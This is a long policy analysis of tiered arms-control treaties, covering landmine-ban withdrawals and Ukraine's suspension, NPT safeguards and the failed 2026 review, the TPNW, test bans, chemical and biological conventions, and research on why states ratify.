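The 14 states that belong only to the protocol include the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan, so membership totals alone make the protocol look weaker than it is. The ban has wider membership in most regions. *Universalization*, on the website of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's secretariat, notes that the ban's members include every state in sub-Saharan Africa and every state in the Americas except Cuba and the United States. They also include 34 of the 50 countries that once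 produced antipersonnel mines.

Some of the countries where mines do the most harm have joined neither treaty. Human Rights Watch lists Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as mine users outside the ban, and only Russia among them has accepted the protocol. Myanmar had the most recorded casualties of any country for the third year running, with 1,891 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2025.

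### Fighting beside an ally in another tier

The mine ban forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. Most NATO countries joined the ban while the United States kept its mines, so an officer on a joint operation could worry that planning an attack with American colleagues counted as assistance. The treaty does not allow reservations. Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Montenegro, Poland, Serbia and the United Kingdom instead declared that merely taking part in joint operations with a state outside the ban would not break it.

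Australia went further. It understands "use" to mean physically laying mines, which leaves its forces free to benefit from mines that someone else has laid. It understands "assist" to mean direct physical participation, so Australian soldiers could provide security for an ally's troops while those troops did something the treaty forbids. Other members could argue that a statement that narrows a duty this much works as a reservation rather than an interpretation, whatever Australia calls it.

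Another dispute concerned American mines crossing allied territory. The ban defines transfer as involving, "in addition to the physical movement" of mines into or out of a country, the transfer of title to and control over them. Maslen and Herby report disagreement over whether a shipment must meet both conditions or only one to count as a transfer. If both are necessary, the United States can move its own mines through an allied country without making a transfer, because it still owns them on arrival. If movement alone is enough, the host has allowed a prohibited transfer.

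The cluster munitions convention, drafted a decade later, deals with joint operations in Article 21. Members must encourage other states to join and make their best efforts to discourage them from using the weapons. Members may take part in military operations with states outside the convention that might use cluster munitions. But they still may not produce or acquire the weapons, themselves use, stockpile or transfer them, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is within their exclusive control.

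Suppose a Norwegian officer calls for an American air strike. If the American pilot chooses the weapon, the officer does not break the convention, even if the pilot drops cluster bombs. She would break it by asking for cluster bombs when the choice was hers alone. The rule makes alliances workable, but it does not settle the many cases in which the officer has some say in the choice but not sole control.

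Article 21 does not mention foreign stockpiles. Some governments, and the campaigners who pressed for the convention, say that storing an ally's cluster munitions is assistance, which Article 1 forbids. Australia disagrees, and its 2012 law lets visiting forces from countries outside the convention keep the weapons on Australian bases and move them through the country. In practice, the outcome has depended on the host country. The United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway and the United Kingdom in 2010, after both countries had joined the convention.

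A weapons transfer between states in different tiers can violate one state's treaty obligations but not the other's. In November and December 2024 the United States announced that it would give Ukraine antipersonnel mines, Arms Control Today reports. The ban prohibited Ukraine from acquiring them, but the protocol did not forbid the United States to supply them if they met its technical limits, because Ukraine is also a party to the protocol. Such problems may become more common because the US policy of December 2025 removed geographical limits on deploying mines and let regional commanders decide where and when to use "non-persistent" ones.

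### Six exits from two bans

Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, the government gave notice on 6 September, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025. The government argued that Russia's war had made the region more dangerous and that Lithuania needed a full range of conventional weapons.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban, and Finland's government soon proposed the same. The withdrawals that followed were the first in the treaty's history. The dates below come from the United Nations lists and, for the withdrawals, from the Dutch government's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*.

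| State | Accepted the protocol | Joined the ban | Gave notice | Left the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2000 | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2002 | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 1998 | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 1998 | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2003 | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

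Article 20 of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention requires a withdrawing state to notify every other party, the depositary and the UN Security Council, and to explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the state is then at war, when the war ends.

Estonia wrote in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025) that it needed "the broadest possible flexibility of action" and that mines, combined with other weapons, could help restrict an invading force. It called its withdrawal a limited and proportionate response. Poland told the United Nations (2025) that staying in the treaty put it at a grave disadvantage, because hostile actors might exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint".

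Poland condemns both Russia and Belarus in its notice of withdrawal. Its argument fits Russia, which never joined the ban, but it fits Belarus, a member since 2004, less well. The Polish government could reply that a treaty promise from Belarus offers little assurance, but that would be a complaint about trust and verification more than about unequal membership.

The wartime clause may have hastened the exits. In *Legality and Reality*, written for the Estonian think tank ICDS, Delval and Rogers argue that the five governments saw that Ukraine could not lawfully withdraw during its war and decided to leave while they still could. The drafters meant to stop a state from dropping its obligations when it most wanted to use mines. But the clause also gives a government that intends to obey it a reason to leave before a war starts, even if that government hopes never to use mines.

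The other parties could not prevent the withdrawals. At their meeting in December 2025, they expressed "regret" and called them a setback. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this wording was too weak, while some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns.

Several of the five soon made plans to obtain mines. The National (2026), drawing on the *Landmine Monitor 2026*, reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026. That is more than a quarter as many as all the ban's members have destroyed. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Brussels Signal (2025), citing the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, reported that Lithuania would begin production in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland. Latvia has also indicated that it intends to develop or acquire mines. Human Rights Watch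 does not include Estonia among the states with such plans.

### What the protocol still forbids the five

The depositary's copy of September 2025, which predates the five states' exits from the ban, lists them all as parties to the amended protocol. The Dutch government's list of August 2026 still includes all five and records no notice of withdrawal from the protocol. Such a notice takes effect only after a year, so all five remain bound until at least August 2027.

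For Poland, this means all 15 million mines must be detectable. If it lays mines by hand along its border that are meant to last for years, it must mark and guard the minefields and keep civilians out. If its forces scatter mines from aircraft or artillery during an invasion, the 30-day and 120-day limits apply. Poland must also record where its minefields are, clear or maintain those under its control once active hostilities end, and keep the mines away from armed groups. The protocol does not limit how many mines Poland can buy.

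Some of these duties are easier to keep in peacetime than under attack. According to ICDS, the Baltic states are building a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep but would lay antipersonnel mines there only if fighting began. Soldiers would then have to fence and mark minefields while the enemy advanced, or use self-destructing mines that need replacing if the war lasts for months. The weaker protocol could therefore affect which mines these governments buy now and how they use them later.

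Finland made a further commitment when it accepted the protocol in 1998, declaring its understanding that any provisions suited to peacetime apply at all times. The Dutch list contains no similar declaration from Poland. Estonia's withdrawal note reaffirms the Geneva Conventions and their additional protocols but does not mention the amended mines protocol, which contains the most detailed rules on mines that Estonia still has to follow.

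The ban also limits Poland through its allies. The National reports that Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies, but 26 of NATO's 32 members have joined the ban and may not acquire them. Within NATO, Poland could sell only to the United States and the four other states that left the ban.

When Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention, far fewer restrictions remained. Lithuania has accepted the CCW's protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, and the general laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks. But no treaty restricts how Lithuania may build or use cluster munitions in the way the amended protocol restricts mines. The draft that the CCW's parties rejected in 2011 would have supplied such rules, though permissive ones, if Lithuania had accepted it.

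### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the ban

Ukraine could give notice of withdrawal, but under Article 20 it would not take effect until the war ended. According to Mine Action Review, Ukraine's president announced on 29 June 2025 a decision to withdraw. In a notice the United Nations circulated as *Ukraine* (2025), the government later said it had decided instead to suspend the treaty from 17 July, "in accordance with the provisions of the Vienna Convention".

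That short notice did not name a provision. *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) reports that Ukraine's law on the suspension relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. A state that invokes the article must show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that circumstances like the present ones did not exist when Ukraine signed and ratified the ban, and that nobody could have foreseen them.

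This argument has some merit, but the treaty's text makes it hard to accept. Ukraine ratified in 2005, when a full-scale Russian invasion seemed remote, and its forces are now under a restriction that Russia, which uses mines extensively, does not share. But members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the mines, and Article 20 expressly provides for a party that is at war. The delegations in Oslo also foresaw that a threatened government would want its mines back, and they considered and rejected an exception for exceptional national security circumstances.

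Ukraine's procedure was also open to challenge. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention normally gives other parties at least three months to object before a state acts, except in cases of special urgency. Ukraine notified them a day after its chosen suspension date. It could plead urgency, but an objection would still leave it in a legal dispute. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* lists Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among the states that formally objected.

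The ban's members rejected the suspension in the final report of their December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend. According to Arms Control Today, they said that no party may pause the treaty or its duties under it, and called on Ukraine to engage further with them. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines in Ukraine, argued that accepting the suspension would have let governments set aside their duties in wartime, when civilians most need them.

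None of this stopped Ukraine from making and using mines, including 3D-printed ones and others that its forces drop from drones. ICDS notes that other parties could try to bring legal proceedings, but a state that Ukraine's mines had not harmed would first have to establish that each member owes its duties under the ban to all the others.

Even if Ukraine had validly suspended the ban, it would still have been bound by the amended protocol, the stricter of the mine treaties it shares with Russia. Ukraine accepted the protocol in 1999 and Russia in 2005. The protocol treats mines dropped from an aircraft as remotely delivered, and a drone probably counts as an aircraft. If so, the same self-destruction rules apply to the mines Ukraine drops from drones as to Russia's scattered mines.

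### Three states join

Three states joined the mine ban while five were leaving. The treaty took effect for the Marshall Islands on 1 September 2025, for Tonga on 1 December 2025 and for Lebanon on 1 November 2026. As a result, membership fell from 164 at the start of 2025 to 162.

The five states that left are much more important militarily than the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined, though each state counts equally in the totals. The five have land borders with Russia or Belarus and had planned their defences around the possibility of invasion. The Marshall Islands and Tonga are small Pacific countries with no land borders to mine, so they gave up little by joining. Their membership strengthens the case that the ban is a worldwide rule, but it does not replace the restraint that Poland and Finland have given up.

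Lebanon is a better test, because it joined during a conflict on its own territory. In a statement to the *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Geneva, 15-18 June 2026*, Norwegian People's Aid (2026) said this showed that no exceptional circumstances could justify using the mines. The Polish or Finnish government could answer that Lebanon's choice is little evidence of whether mines would help to stop a Russian army. Still, Lebanon accepted the kind of asymmetry that Poland had called intolerable. Israel belongs to the protocol but not to the ban, so Lebanon has given up a weapon that Israel may still lawfully use against it.

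## Unequal classes and added duties in nuclear, chemical and biological agreements

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its members into two classes, nuclear and non-nuclear, with unequal duties, whereas every member of the mine ban has the same duties. Governments have since built further agreements around the NPT, some adding inspections and others adding prohibitions.

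### Two classes of member

Under Article IX of the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, after giving up its arsenal. Moving the cut-off date would require an amendment, which any of the five could veto. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

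The two classes exchange promises. The five agree not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. The rest agree not to make or acquire them and to accept inspections, and they keep a right to civil nuclear energy. Under Article VI, every party undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. *A Broken Bargain*, an essay from the British think tank BASIC, argues that these promises depend on one another but that governments increasingly interpret them as separate.

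The promises also differ in how easily they can be verified. Inspectors can look for a secret enrichment plant, but Article VI, on disarmament, sets no date, number of warheads or test of good faith. APLN's *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, from a network of Asia-Pacific policy figures, lists the failure to disarm as one of the treaty's oldest strains. UNODA recorded growing frustration among non-nuclear states at a preparatory meeting in 2024.

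As a partial answer, the nuclear powers can point to the fall in warheads worldwide, from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and some countries are now adding warheads.

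Defenders of the NPT judge it by how few states have nuclear weapons. NTI, an American foundation that works on nuclear risks, credits the treaty and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Nobody can check that number, since many countries might have chosen not to build weapons anyway or relied on an ally's. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa dismantled its own before joining the treaty in 1991.

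### The failed review of 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty and adopt their conclusions by consensus. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the breakdown largely to a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

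The conference's president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, never put the draft forward for adoption. He then asked for a procedural agreement on strengthening future reviews, and Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). By then, negotiators had cut any mention of North Korea's weapons and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that blaming the Iran dispute obscures how weak the draft had become.

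A failed review leaves every legal duty in place, but it deprives the non-nuclear states of new disarmament commitments, which they have few other ways to obtain from all five nuclear powers at once.

A dissatisfied member can also leave. Article X permits withdrawal on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized a country's supreme interests. Supporters of an Iranian bill to withdraw argue that membership did not protect Iran from attack by nuclear powers, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Iranian MPs were still debating an exit in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

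North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It did so in 2003, and the other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. This probably explains why Wan counts 190 parties and AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) counts 191.

After leaving the mine ban, Finland is still bound by the CCW's mine protocol. Leaving the NPT would free Iran from more, because the standard inspection agreement under the NPT lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty. Iran could therefore end both its treaty duties and its inspection duties with one notice.

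### Basic safeguards and the Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspects nuclear sites through checks it calls safeguards. Each non-nuclear member of the NPT must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors audit the records, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits.

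The core of the method is a balance sheet:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30. It should have 90. If inspectors find only 82, the missing 8 kilograms are what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could build a bomb. The agency must also decide whether measurement error could explain the gap.

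This arithmetic covers only material that a state has declared. In the early 1990s the world learned of Iraq's secret weapons programme and of the one South Africa had dismantled, while North Korea failed to give the IAEA accurate declarations. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains that these cases showed the agency needed more tools to look for undeclared material.

The agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may go to any place on a nuclear site, normally with a day's notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection. They can also visit other declared locations and wipe surfaces to check for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium.

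The protocol is voluntary, so it adds a separate tier of verification on top of the compulsory one. Its main benefit to the IAEA is that the agency can eventually conclude that all of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, which it calls the broader conclusion. If a state has only the basic agreement, the agency can conclude this only about the material the state declared. The EU told the IAEA's board in June 2026 that the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both the basic agreement and the protocol.

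The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with a safeguards agreement on 30 June 2025, and 144 with an Additional Protocol. The table breaks down these totals by type of agreement.

| Position in June 2025 | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 138 | Japan, Germany, South Africa |
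| Comprehensive agreement only | 45 | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, North Korea |
| Voluntary agreement and Additional Protocol | 5 | The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states |
| Agreement on particular facilities or items, with Additional Protocol | 1 | India |
| Agreement on particular facilities or items only | 2 | Israel, Pakistan |

Three non-nuclear members of the NPT still had no comprehensive agreement in force at that date. Two of them, Guinea and Somalia, brought both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol into force in 2026, which raises the first row to at least 140. The protocol has spread slowly among the rest. The IAEA counted 144 states with one in 2025, only seven more than four years earlier.

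The five nuclear-weapon states appear in the table because they volunteered for safeguards agreements, which the NPT does not require of them. The Arms Control Association notes that these agreements cover selected civilian facilities, so an inspector can check a British or Chinese power station without learning anything about either country's warheads. This inequality is part of the treaty's bargain, but non-nuclear states have reason to resent it.

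The system also has a lower tier for states with little or no nuclear material, which can sign a small quantities protocol that suspends many of the basic duties. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original version was a weakness, because it suspended even the agency's right to inspect, and approved a stricter text. The agency could not impose the change, because each state had to agree to amend or cancel its own protocol. By June 2025, 86 states with comprehensive agreements had the new version in operation and 13 still had the old one. The agency no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for those 13.

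A state that accepts more verification duties does not always face more inspections. The IAEA estimates how quickly each state could acquire material for a bomb by each possible route, and gives the fastest routes the most attention. By June 2025 it had applied a refined version of this method to 45 states, all of which had both instruments and the broader conclusion. Almost all of them could expect no more field visits than before.

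Even the compulsory tier works only if a government lets inspectors in. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) records. A year later the IAEA (2026) reported that it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since June 2025, and that the Bushehr power plant was the only place in Iran where it could carry out its verification work. Iran had applied an Additional Protocol provisionally for several years but never brought it into force. The wider access rights it provides would not have helped much once inspectors could not use the narrower ones.

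### A ban for everyone

Some non-nuclear states lost patience with Article VI and wrote a treaty without the two classes. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) passed by 122 votes to one in July 2017, at a UN conference that no single government could block, and took effect in January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory, according to the UN's *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. They must also help victims of nuclear use and testing, and clean up contaminated land.

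A nuclear-armed state can disarm and then join the treaty, or join first and destroy its weapons on an agreed timetable. None has tried either route. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, held from 30 November to 4 December 2026. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports 75 parties, another 26 states that have signed but not ratified, and 46 observers.

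Every party to the TPNW has also joined the NPT in its own right, except the Cook Islands and Niue, whose foreign relations were long tied to New Zealand's. Three-fifths of the NPT's members have not joined the TPNW, including every NATO country. If Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye joined, they would have to have the American nuclear bombs they are widely understood to host removed. Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons on their soil but rely on American ones for protection, and the TPNW forbids its parties from encouraging anyone to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

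The five NPT nuclear powers declared in 2018 that the TPNW contradicts the older treaty and risks undermining it. NATO governments have made similar complaints, including one about inspections. The TPNW obliges a non-nuclear member to keep the safeguards it had in force when the treaty took effect, but does not make the Additional Protocol compulsory. Critics object that this relies on an inspection standard that failed in Iraq. Supporters can reply that the NPT doesn't require the Additional Protocol either, and that the TPNW requires members that already had one to keep it. The TPNW is therefore at least as strict as the NPT on inspections, though it could have been stricter.

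The critics also fear that a government could quit the NPT and cite its TPNW membership as proof of good intentions, though no state has left the NPT for the TPNW. Article 18 of the TPNW preserves members' duties under earlier agreements only where those duties are "consistent with" the new treaty, which some read as overriding the NPT. It is hard to find an NPT duty that the TPNW would override, since the NPT does not require any state to keep nuclear weapons.

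The NPT's review conferences give little support to the broader objection that the TPNW has split the NPT's members and made agreement among them harder. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed meeting on the Middle East, two years before the TPNW existed. The next two failed over Ukraine and Iran.

Members insist that the two treaties are complementary. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that delegations affirmed this in New York. One speaker there, Do Hung Viet, had presided over the failed NPT review six months earlier. Members argue that the ban carries out Article VI and gives states that want disarmament something to do while the nuclear powers refuse to negotiate.

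There is less evidence that it has changed the nuclear powers' behaviour. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before the conference, and that France had just widened its compensation law. The timing suggests a link, but both steps concern past tests and neither reduces a nuclear arsenal. The parties agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by testing with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund. They also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as they add AI to command and early warning systems.

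### Three test bans

Governments tightened the limits on nuclear tests in steps, and each step left the earlier treaty standing.

| Treaty | What it forbids | Who has accepted it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | More than 120 states | Since 1963 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | United States and Russia | Since 1990 |
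| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | 178 states had ratified by 2025 | No |

The 1963 treaty did not ban underground testing, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell a small buried explosion from an earthquake. It ended most radioactive fallout but not the arms race, since the two powers moved their tests underground. The 1974 treaty still allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The two governments said they would observe this limit from 1976, but the treaty took effect only after they had agreed on better ways to measure each other's explosions.

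India blocked the comprehensive ban in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority in September 1996. This avoided the veto on adoption, but Article XIV gives each of 44 named states a veto over entry into force, because all of them must ratify the treaty first. They are the states that took part in the conference's 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors.

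Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a strict condition, because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to continue. But the clause means that any of the 44 can keep the treaty out of force for everyone, even for states that have never considered testing. India objected to being on the list at all and regarded it as an attempt to force its hand. Nine ratifications are missing:

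- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

The ban has still had considerable effect. Only North Korea openly set off a nuclear explosion in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998. A preparatory body in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's tests, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

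The older treaties would matter again if testing resumed. The diluted NPT draft of 2026 still mentioned that risk for Russia, China and the United States. Seven of the nine missing states belong to the 1963 treaty and could test only underground. The United States and Russia must also keep within the 150-kiloton limit. China and North Korea never joined the 1963 treaty, and the 150-kiloton limit does not apply to them either. China has signed the comprehensive ban and so must not defeat that treaty's purpose, but North Korea has not signed it.

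### From the Geneva Protocol to full bans on gas and germ weapons

Nearly every state did move from a weak rule on chemical weapons to a strict one. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, adopted after the gas attacks of the First World War, prohibits using poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It does not ban making or storing them, and it binds its parties only in relation to one another.

Many states weakened the protocol further with reservations. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, among others, declared that they would stop observing it towards any enemy that broke it, or whose allies did. The protocol was in effect a promise by these states not to use gas first. A government that planned to retaliate needed its own gas, so the rule gave it a reason to stockpile it.

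Armies fighting in Europe did not use gas against each other in battle during the Second World War, although fear of retaliation probably had as much to do with this as the Geneva Protocol. The protocol failed when the victim could not retaliate with chemical weapons. Italy gassed Ethiopian forces in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. All four countries were parties to the protocol at the time.

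Governments spent years trying to ban possession of chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. Armies valued these less than chemical weapons because they act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. The United States renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling them, and Article IX commits its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons.

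The Biological Weapons Convention was easy to agree on partly because it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Members later tried to negotiate a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators. The convention now has almost 190 parties but still has no inspection system.

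Negotiators took another two decades to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993. It prohibits making, holding and using chemical weapons, including in retaliation, and allows no reservations to its articles. Members must declare and destroy their stocks, and inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague check that they do. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. Any member can request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has.

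This became possible mainly because the superpowers changed their position. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the American demands to keep a small reserve and a right to retaliate. Both countries could give up chemical weapons because they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Ageing gas shells were also expensive to guard and of doubtful use against troops with protective suits. Iraq's gas attacks had shown what smaller states might do with such weapons.

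Chemical companies also helped design and test the inspections, which made it harder to argue that verification would ruin their business. The convention bars its members from trading the most dangerous chemicals with outsiders, and since 2000 the restriction has covered a second list that includes some chemicals with ordinary industrial uses. A state with a chemical industry therefore had a commercial reason to join even if it had no weapons to give up.

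The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications, from any states, so no single government could hold it up. Hungary supplied the 65th in October 1996, which set the starting date at 29 April 1997. That date put pressure on the United States. If it had not joined by then, its companies would have faced trade restrictions and its government would have had no part in setting up the new organisation. The Senate approved the convention five days before the deadline. The convention took effect without Russia, which joined that November. The test ban treaty, negotiated in the same decade, could not take effect until 44 named states had ratified it, so it gave reluctant governments no similar reason to hurry.

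The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 parties, more than the Geneva Protocol it built on. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the chemical weapons that members had declared. Membership has not ended cheating, however. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and the convention's investigators attributed several chemical attacks after it joined to Syrian government forces.

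Egypt, Israel and North Korea remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention but belong to the Geneva Protocol. Neither treaty prohibits them from building chemical weapons, but they have promised not to use them against the protocol's other parties.

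## Why states accept some tiers and refuse others

Egypt, Israel and North Korea have accepted some limits on chemical weapons but not stricter ones, as India has on landmines. Political scientists have proposed many reasons for such decisions, and each reason leads to different expectations about which states will do the same.

### Eight possible reasons

| Reason | Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
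| Military need | Governments keep weapons that their forces expect to use | States that own, make or have used a weapon accept rules on its use but refuse to give it up |
| Threatening neighbours | A government that fears attack keeps its options open | Refusals cluster along hostile borders, and members leave when a neighbour becomes more dangerous |
| Alliance commitments | A state avoids duties that would obstruct an ally or cost it the ally's protection | Allies refuse the same tiers, even if they do not own the weapon |
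| Cost of compliance | Destroying stocks, clearing land and hosting inspectors take money and staff | States with little to destroy join early; poor states with large stocks join late |
| Domestic hurdles | A government may want a treaty that its legislature rejects | States sign and then fail to ratify, above all where ratification needs a large majority |
| Regional imitation | Governments follow their neighbours | A state becomes more likely to join as more of its region joins |
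| Regime type | Democracies accept legal limits more readily | Democracies join more tiers, and sooner |
| Cheap reputation | A weak tier brings credit for little change | States that refuse the strict tier join a weak one that leaves their plans intact |

Some of these explanations are hard to tell apart. A government that keeps mines because it fears its neighbour fits the first two rows. Partial membership is also hard to explain by a trait that stays the same across treaties. India had the same constitution and neighbours when it accepted the mines protocol as when it refused the ban, so neither can explain the difference unless the ban also requires more of India than the protocol does.

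Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts the explanations for joining nuclear treaties into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, domestic politics, and benefits that depend on the treaty. The last group covers rewards such as the access to chemical trade that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention get. Herzog thinks that several causes usually act together and that researchers have not yet settled which theories are right. He also points out that most states renounce nuclear weapons even though every state gives something up by doing so, because no government knows what threats it will face in thirty years.

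### How quickly states join

Much of the statistical work uses survival analysis, which is best known in medicine for measuring how long patients live after treatment. For treaties, it measures how long each state stays outside before it ratifies. Suppose 100 states could join a new treaty and 20 do so in the first year. The rate of joining, called the hazard, is 20/100, or 20 percent. If another 20 join in the second year, the hazard rises to 20/80, or 25 percent, because only 80 states were still outside.

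The researcher then compares the hazard for different kinds of state. A common version of the model is:

*hazard = baseline hazard × e^(b × x)*

Here *x* might be 1 for a democracy and 0 for any other state, and the data determine *b*. If *e^b* is 2, democracies outside the treaty join at twice the rate of other states outside it. States that have not joined by the time the data end count as "not yet" rather than "never". This matters for arms treaties because ratification can take decades, and the Marshall Islands took 27 years to ratify the mine ban.

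Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, applies this method to the CCW, the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. When he wrote, 125 of the 197 states that could join had ratified the CCW, 164 the Mine Ban Treaty and 110 the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Earlier scholars mostly credited these treaties to campaigners and like-minded governments, who changed what the world thought of the weapons. Karlas objects that this pressure cannot explain why some states ratified and others did not, because every state was exposed to it.

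He argues that democracies, and states in regions where many others have ratified, are more likely to join, while an insecure environment prevents or delays ratification. He adds that the strength of these effects depends on how much security a state gives up under the treaty. If he is right, a hostile neighbour should deter a government more from joining the mine ban than from joining the CCW, which lets its members keep most of the weapons it covers.

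That last step makes the argument useful for tiers, but the study counts the CCW as one treaty, so South Korea, which joined with the minimum of two protocols, counts the same as a state that accepted them all. The study also explains why states join but not why they leave, so Finland counts as having joined the mine ban, though it has since left. Finally, neighbours often face the same threats, so the regional effect may arise without states copying one another.

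Two papers by Karlas suggest that the results depend on the weapon. In *Multilateral arms control*, he studied eight treaties and 205 states from 1963 to 2018 and found that democracies ratified faster, as did states with close ties to countries that had already ratified, though threats and possession of the weapon altered these effects. In *Why and when states adopt commitments on weapons of mass destruction*, he proposes that insecurity *speeds up* ratification of treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This may be because a threatened state without such weapons has much to gain if its rivals give them up, whereas landmines are a weapon it could easily use itself.

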